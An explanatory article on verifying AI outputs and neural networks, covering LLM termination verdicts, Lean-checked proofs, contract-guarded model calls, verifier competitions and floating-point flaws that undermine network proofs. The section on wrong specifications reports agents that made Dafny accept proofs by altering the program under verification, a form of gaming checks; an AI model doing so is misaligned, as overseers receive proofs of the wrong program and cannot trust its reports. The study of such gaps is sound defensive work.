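A language model can state that a program terminates without giving a proof, leaving a checker nothing to check. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, measured how often such verdicts are right and how often models can support them. They tested five models on 2,328 C programs from the 2025 edition of SV-COMP, a competition for verification tools. About two thirds of the programs terminate on every input.

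A verdict of non-termination had to include a witness, which is a graph of program states with a cycle that describes an endless run. UAutomizer, an established verification tool, then checked the witness. A verdict of termination needed no evidence. The competition's rules award points as follows:

| Verdict | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Terminates | 2 | −32 |
| Doesn't terminate, with a valid witness | 1 | – |
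| Doesn't terminate, without a valid witness | 0 | −16 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

With these penalties, answering "terminates" beats answering "unknown" only if the model is right more than 94% of the time.

Sultan and colleagues generated 20 answers per program. In one version of the test, they scored a single answer chosen at random. In the other, they chose ten and replaced the verdict with "unknown" if any of the ten disagreed. The scores below are from the second version:

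| Model | Score | Correct non-termination verdicts with a valid witness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 27.3% |

Only PROTON, the competition winner, scored higher than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The weaker models scored much higher when they abstained after their answers disagreed. With single answers, Qwen3-32B scored only 225 and GPT-4o scored −5,145.

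The last column shows the gap between correct verdicts and checkable ones. A system that released non-termination verdicts only with a valid witness would discard almost 60% of GPT-5's correct ones. GPT-5 made no formatting errors. Its witnesses were rejected because the graphs did not describe a possible endless run.

The models gave no evidence for their verdicts of termination, which earned most of the points. The scores therefore don't justify trusting any single verdict, though they are good evidence that these models can judge termination on this benchmark. But SV-COMP publishes its programs with the expected answers, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Newer models may do better at both verdicts and witnesses.

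A model could support a verdict that a program terminates by writing a ranking function for a verifier to check. In *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), a model writes both a Dafny program and everything Dafny needs for the proof. When verification fails, Dafny's feedback guides the next attempt.

### Proofs written by language models and checked in Lean

Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote it. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, gave models 423 specifications and asked them to write code for each, with a Lean proof that the code meets the specification. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95.0% with at most 50 model calls per task. The budget ran out on the other 21 or so, but correct programs for them may still exist.

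The same check works for new mathematics. Kim, Ryu and Das Gupta, in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research*, present AutoOPT, a system from August 2026 that looks for the gradient method with the best worst-case guarantee on a given class of functions. It works in four stages, and the researchers approve the results of each stage before the next begins:

1. A numerical search finds good step sizes. It extends performance estimation by treating the step sizes as unknowns too.
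2. A language model looks for formulas that fit the numbers and drafts a proof that covers any number of steps.
3. An agent rewrites the theorem and proof in Lean. After Lean has accepted the proof, a second program confirms exactly which statement it establishes and which assumptions it uses.
4. The researchers interpret the result and write the paper.

One result is a new method for making the gradient of a smooth convex function small. Let L limit how fast the gradient can change, and let d be the distance from the starting point to a minimum. After N steps, the squared length of the gradient is at most

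ϖ⁴ L² d² / (N + 1)⁴

where ϖ is about 2.622. At the start it can be as large as L²d², and after 20 steps it is at most about 0.00024 L²d². This guarantee is about 1.35 times better than the previous best. The other result is a formula and proof for a method that researchers had previously known only as lists of numbers.

In the first case, the language model worked from numerical results for 1 to 25 steps, of which the search had established only the first five as the best possible. This doesn't weaken the theorem, because the Lean proof doesn't depend on how anyone found the formula.

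Lean confirmed the convergence theorems for both methods, but not that they match the theorems stated in the paper. A formal statement can be weaker than intended, and Kim and colleagues record a result as formally verified only after people have compared the two versions. Suppose someone added the seemingly harmless condition that the function never exceeds some fixed value. A convex function on the whole space that has an upper limit must be constant, so its gradient is zero everywhere. Lean would accept the resulting theorem even though it would be trivially true and useless.

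People also had to judge whether the results mattered. Kim and colleagues argue that AI has made correct new proofs plentiful, so researchers should hold back correct results that are not interesting enough.

### A contract for every model call

A checker by itself can leave the system without an answer. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, avoid this by attaching a contract and a fallback to every model call. The contract states what the output must satisfy. The fallback is an ordinary program, and Dafny proves before the run that it meets the contract. Each call then works like this:

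1. The program prompts the model and tests the output against the contract.
2. If the output passes, the program returns it.
3. If it fails, the program adds the failed conditions to the next prompt and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts (five in the experiments).
4. If every attempt fails, the program returns the fallback's output.

The construction resembles Melo and colleagues' output filter but adds retries and a machine-checked fallback, so every output it returns meets the contract whatever the model's weights are. Each call also terminates, because the number of attempts and the length of each model output are capped and the other parts provably terminate.

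SEVerA also uses these contracts to prove properties of whole programs. One example task is to recover an unknown function from noisy data, given that the function is at least x^0.8 for x between 0 and 1 and at least √x for larger x. A language model proposed the program a × x^d, where small networks supply a and d. Their contracts keep a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. For x between 0 and 1, x^d is at least x^0.8 because d is at most 0.8. For larger x, x^d is at least √x because d is at least 0.5. Since a is at least 1, the program meets both bounds whatever the networks learn. Training could then fit the data freely, and it produced a = 1.11 and d = 0.503, very close to the true function, √(1.23x).

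Banerjee and colleagues compared SEVerA with the bare language model on several other tasks. In none of them did SEVerA break a rule in the contract:

| Task | Bare model breaks the rules | Bare model succeeds | SEVerA succeeds | SEVerA's output comes from the fallback | Running time compared with bare model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof annotations, HumanEvalDafny | 8.1% | 73.7% | 97.0% | 5.1% | 1.9 times |
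| Proof annotations, DafnyBench | 10.3% | 68.7% | 89.1% | 7.9% | 2.5 times |
| Customer service, retail | 76.3% | 11.3% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 1.4 times |
| Customer service, airline | 68.4% | 13.2% | 52.6% | 21.6% | 1.3 times |
| Formulas for maths problems | 10.6% | 38.3% | 66.0% | 2.1% | 1.1 times |

Much of the improvement comes from SEVerA's search for better agent programs and, in the last task, from further training. Without the contracts, the search still reached 84.8% on HumanEvalDafny and 44.7% on the airline task.

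A contract can require no more than the fallback can deliver, a limit on the guarantee that the table doesn't show. In the annotation tasks, the model has to add invariants and similar statements so that Dafny can verify a given program. The contract only requires that Dafny can read the output and that the program itself is unchanged. The fallback satisfies this contract by returning the input untouched. A contract that also required successful verification would need a fallback that could verify every program. Similarly, every action in the airline task obeyed the encoded rules, yet 47.4% of the customers' requests remained unresolved.

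The guarantee also depends on statements about library functions that users supply and SEVerA assumes without proof. One of them, as printed in the paper, is that for every x up to 1, raising the exponent of x never increases the result. This is true for x between 0 and 1 but false for −2, where raising the exponent from 1 to 2 increases the result from −2 to 4. The example above uses only non-negative x, so its result still holds. But a verifier that assumes a false statement may prove other false ones. Banerjee and colleagues also assume that Dafny correctly translates verified programs into the Python code that runs.

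### What if the specification is wrong?

The main objection to relying on a checker is that it enforces only the specification it has, so a learned component may satisfy a weak specification without doing the job. Some agents working on proof annotations have already done this. They got the Dafny verifier to accept the program by altering it, for example by changing a variable's starting value, so the resulting proof was valid but applied to a different program.

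On HumanEvalDafny, 76.8% of the bare model's outputs verified, but only 73.7% both verified and preserved the original program. Earlier checks that compared the output with the original as text missed some changes to the program. SEVerA compares their parsed structure instead.

Defenders of the method reply that a specification is much shorter than the learner and easier to inspect. SEVerA's contract for annotations has two conditions, while Qwen3-8B, the model in its customer-service tests, has about 8 billion weights. People can read two conditions and test them on deliberately bad outputs. For example, if a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, an empty list passes whatever the input was. Once people notice this, they can also require the output to contain the same items as the input, and that requirement then applies to every later output from any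 model.

This is a good reason to prefer checking outputs to trusting a network, but it doesn't make short specifications safe. "The program verifies" is about as short as a requirement can be, and agents still found the gap in it. A short statement may also rely on long definitions, and an error in any of them changes its meaning. Experts also don't always agree on what a specification should require. Wesselink and colleagues couldn't say whether their minimax counterexample exposed a fault in the algorithm or in their criterion.

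The reply is most convincing when the specification captures everything the user wants, as it does for a greatest common divisor or a satisfying assignment. Nobody has a formal definition of a resolved customer service request. A checker can block a refund that breaks the rules, but only testing can show how often customers get the help they asked for. The completion checks for agent loops had the same weakness, and some accepted documents that contained headings but no text.

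## Does a proof about a neural network hold for the program that runs?

A proof about a neural network holds for the running program only if it covers the arithmetic the program uses. Most network verifiers use a model of the network with exact real numbers, whereas the program rounds after almost every operation. The difference is usually tiny, but researchers have built networks that passed verification and then misclassified almost every image on some computers.

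A single pass through a feed-forward network always ends, so only its correctness needs a proof.

### What network verifiers prove

A verifier for an image classifier usually proves that the network is robust, because nobody has a formal definition of a picture of a cat that could be used to prove the label "cat" is right. The user chooses an input and a small distance ε. The network is robust at that input if it gives the same label to every input whose values each differ from the original by at most ε. For an ordinary digital image, an ε of 1/255 allows every colour value to change by one level out of 256.

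The network scores each label and picks the one with the highest score. The verifier proves robustness by showing that the original label's score stays above every other score throughout the permitted region.

If a network labels a photograph of a dog "cat", a verifier may be able to prove that it also labels all nearby photographs "cat". Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. The proofs cover only the test images and the images near them. For new images, certified accuracy is a guarantee from sampling, like the failure rates of learned optimisers.

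Verifiers can prove more about small control networks because engineers can state what a controller must do. Some of these proofs cover every state within fixed limits.

### Bounds on a tiny network

The simplest method of proof calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network can take. Consider a network with two inputs that computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − 1 and answers "yes" if the result is positive. ReLU is a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. If the original input is (1, 0.5) and ε is 0.1, the bounds are:

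| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2x₁ − x₂ | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Output | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The output is always positive, so the network answers "yes" for every input in the region. A few operations have covered infinitely many inputs.

Interval bounds can also be too loose to prove a true property. For x between −1 and 1, the network 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has a minimum output of 0.5, because the two ReLUs can never both be positive. Interval bounds treat the ReLUs as independent, so they allow both to equal 1 and give a lower bound of −0.5.

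Splitting the region at zero solves the problem. For x between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is zero, so the output is at least 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is zero, and the output is again at least 0.5. The output is therefore positive throughout the region.

Splitting input ranges takes far more computation when there are many inputs. Halving the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image would create 2^3072 regions. Verifiers can instead split on neurons, with one case where a ReLU's input is positive and another where it isn't. Once every ReLU is settled, the network is linear and can be checked exactly, so the search must end. But k unsettled neurons can still lead to 2^k cases.

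No known method avoids this growth in general. Edoardo Manino's test problems for verifiers are logical formulas, of the kind a SAT solver handles, converted into networks with one hidden layer. Each network can produce a certain output exactly when its formula has a solution, so a verifier that always gives the right answer must also be able to solve these formulas. In practice, verifiers split only where the bounds fail. They also track how neurons depend on the inputs, which tightens the bounds, so they need fewer splits.

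### How large a network can a verifier handle?

An annual competition compares verifiers on the same problems and equally expensive hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Its success varied widely between types of network:

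| Networks | Parameters | Problems settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45 |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, which limits how much the neurons' values can vary. On the traffic-sign networks, the winning tool found 36 counterexamples, but no tool proved any property.

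Transformers are hard to verify because they contain more kinds of non-linear operation. The ones in the competition were deliberately small, with only two or three layers. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger.

Training can make networks easier to verify, but the proofs may still take too long. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers for certified robustness and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One classifier labelled 83.5% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. A wider version labelled 85.4% correctly, but its certified accuracy was only 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of images for the first network and 14.3% for the wider one, so the lower certified accuracy doesn't show that the wider network is less robust.

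### Who checks the verifier?

A verifier is itself a program and can give wrong answers. In the competition, 8 of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. Agate, an early version of a new tool, gave 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second and gave none.

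These counts may miss some errors. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but the tools didn't have to supply a certificate when they claimed that a property holds. A false claim can therefore go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, and no other tool reported more than 123. The problem set's designers had already removed most problems with counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers, so ACT's extra results are unconfirmed.

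Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a proof with each claim that a property holds. A separate checker could then confirm the result, as checkers already do for SAT solvers.

### When the order of addition changes the answer

Even a correct proof about the mathematical network may not apply to the program. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about 16 in double precision. Near 10^16, the numbers this format can store are 2 apart, so a program that adds 1 to 10^16 gets 10^16 again. As a result, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. With exact arithmetic, both give 1.

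Single precision, which many neural networks use, has the same problem from about 17 million upwards. Rounding errors also occur with smaller numbers, but their effects are less striking.

A neuron may add up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs the program handles at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

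In the tiny network above, the output is at least 0.2, and rounding errors are far too small to change its sign. But a verifier accepts any positive margin. If the smallest margin is 10^-9 and rounding can change the output by 10^-7, a correct proof about the mathematical network may not hold for the program.

### What researchers found in 2020 and 2025

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make a verifier's result false for the running program, even when the network was trained in the usual way to be robust. They used the verifier MIPVerify on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. For some images, MIPVerify certified that no permitted change would alter the label, but the running program gave a different label to an image within the permitted distance. They found such cases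 for several standard ways of computing the same network, on both ordinary processors and graphics processors. They also showed that a second verifier, CROWN, could wrongly certify a network designed by an attacker.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They ran β-CROWN in three configurations, which made ten in total. The test networks classified handwritten digits, and each contained a hidden fault that depended on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of additions. A configuration passed if it detected the fault on all of the first 100 test images:

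| What triggers the fault | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easiest test | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder test | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest test | 0 of 10 |

DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono passed the harder test. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because they had proved that the methods behind these tools cannot guarantee a pass.

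The clearest evidence comes from the precision test, in which the same network labelled 98.11% of images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. In one of the tests on the order of additions, accuracy changed just as much when the program processed ten images at a time instead of one.

The hardest test is more open to dispute, because its fault appeared in none of the eight computing environments the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should still detect it, since nobody can list every order of operations a complex system might use. None of these results shows how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. The results matter most when someone untrusted supplies the network or its inputs.

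### Why careful rounding is not enough

Several of the verifiers that failed already allow for rounding. They round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the bounds always contain the exact result. But a program that adds in a different order may produce a result outside those bounds.

For example, suppose a verifier and a program add 10^16, 1 and −10^16 in different orders. The verifier first calculates 10^16 − 10^16 and then adds 1. Neither step needs rounding, so both its bounds are exactly 1. The program first adds 1 to 10^16, which rounds to 10^16. It then subtracts 10^16 and returns 0, which is outside the bounds. If the verifier had used the program's order, it would have placed 10^16 + 1 between 10^16 and 10^16 + 2, and the final result between 0 and 2. These bounds contain the results of both orders.

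Szász and colleagues prove that bounds of this kind are reliable if the program always adds in the same order and the verifier uses that order, with the same precision and rounding rules. If the order is unknown or can change, the verifier needs an order that gives safe bounds. Simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always produce one, and the researchers suspect that finding the lowest or highest possible result is computationally intractable in general. They conclude that a sound verifier will have to make strong assumptions about the environment the network runs in, but they don't offer such a verifier.

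The competition has faced the same problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, the organisers ran each counterexample on a fixed version of one program and applied the input limits exactly. If the output met the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample didn't count against tools that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a different implementation could give a different verdict in borderline cases.

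### What would it cost to close the gap?

One remedy is to model the program's arithmetic exactly, including every rounding step. Some automatic solvers can do this in principle. But Jia and Rinard reported in 2020 that the solvers used for neural networks relied on inexact arithmetic to save time. They also reported that methods for analysing rounding did not yet scale to the millions of operations in a network. An exact model would also apply to only one implementation, so a new library version could require a new proof.

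Another remedy is to fix the order of additions. Ordinary bounds with careful rounding are then enough, provided the verifier follows the same order. The main drawback is that the running program may lose much of the speed of parallel hardware. Its operators must also keep to the library, hardware and batch sizes that the proof covers.

A verifier could instead add a safety margin that is large enough for every order. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the error of a sum to roughly the product of the number of terms, the relative rounding error of one operation, and the sum of the terms' absolute values. For the three numbers in the example, the margin is about 4.4, which easily covers the program's result of 0. For 1,000 numbers in single precision whose absolute values add up to 100, the margin is about 0.006. Later layers can magnify this error, so the verifier may fail to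 prove properties that are true. The bound also holds only if the program adds the same terms in some order, and some faster methods for image networks don't. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses robustness proofs for programs that round.

The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, say it soundly accounts for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. They don't make the same claim for GPUs, which verifiers rely on for large networks.

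Integer arithmetic avoids the ordering problem. If a network's weights and intermediate values are whole numbers within a fixed range, and no sum exceeds that range, the program gets the same result whatever order it adds them in. Converting a network to integers can reduce its accuracy, and the proof must then be about the converted network. Giacobbe and colleagues used a similar conversion when they proved properties of circuits. Integer arithmetic is probably the most practical remedy for a small controller on a dedicated chip, but it is much less practical for a large model that runs on many different computers.

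### What the proof takes for granted

Even a proof that accounts for all the rounding applies only to the inputs the user chose. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, notes that most work on attacks against image classifiers limits the size of each change to the image, but real disturbances include rain, fog and alterations to the scene. Fog, for example, can change every pixel by far more than 1/255.

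Some competition problems use more realistic changes. One set covers small camera movements, but these can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another concerns a classifier that screens questions to a chatbot. Its designers generated variations of each sentence, converted them into lists of 30 numbers and drew a box around the results. A verifier can prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box, but a new wording of the same question may fall outside it.

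The proof also takes the network's inputs as given. A collision-avoidance network may give correct advice for every reading in a proven range while a faulty sensor reports the wrong distance. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that verified properties of a model provide practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about its surroundings. They recommend writing down the sensor quality, time limits and operating conditions that each learned component needs, and having the component report "unknown" when those conditions fail. A proof about the network cannot establish that these conditions hold, but a monitor can test some of them while the system runs.

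Finally, the weights may change after verification, for example through further training or compression. If the first weight in the tiny network falls from 2 to 1.5, the output, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, now ranges from −0.25 to 0.25, and the certificate no longer holds. Some tools, including the latest version of NNV, can prove a property for all weights within a small distance of the originals, although retraining can easily move the weights further than that. Software can detect any change by comparing the weights with the verified copy before each run, but the changed network then needs its own proof.
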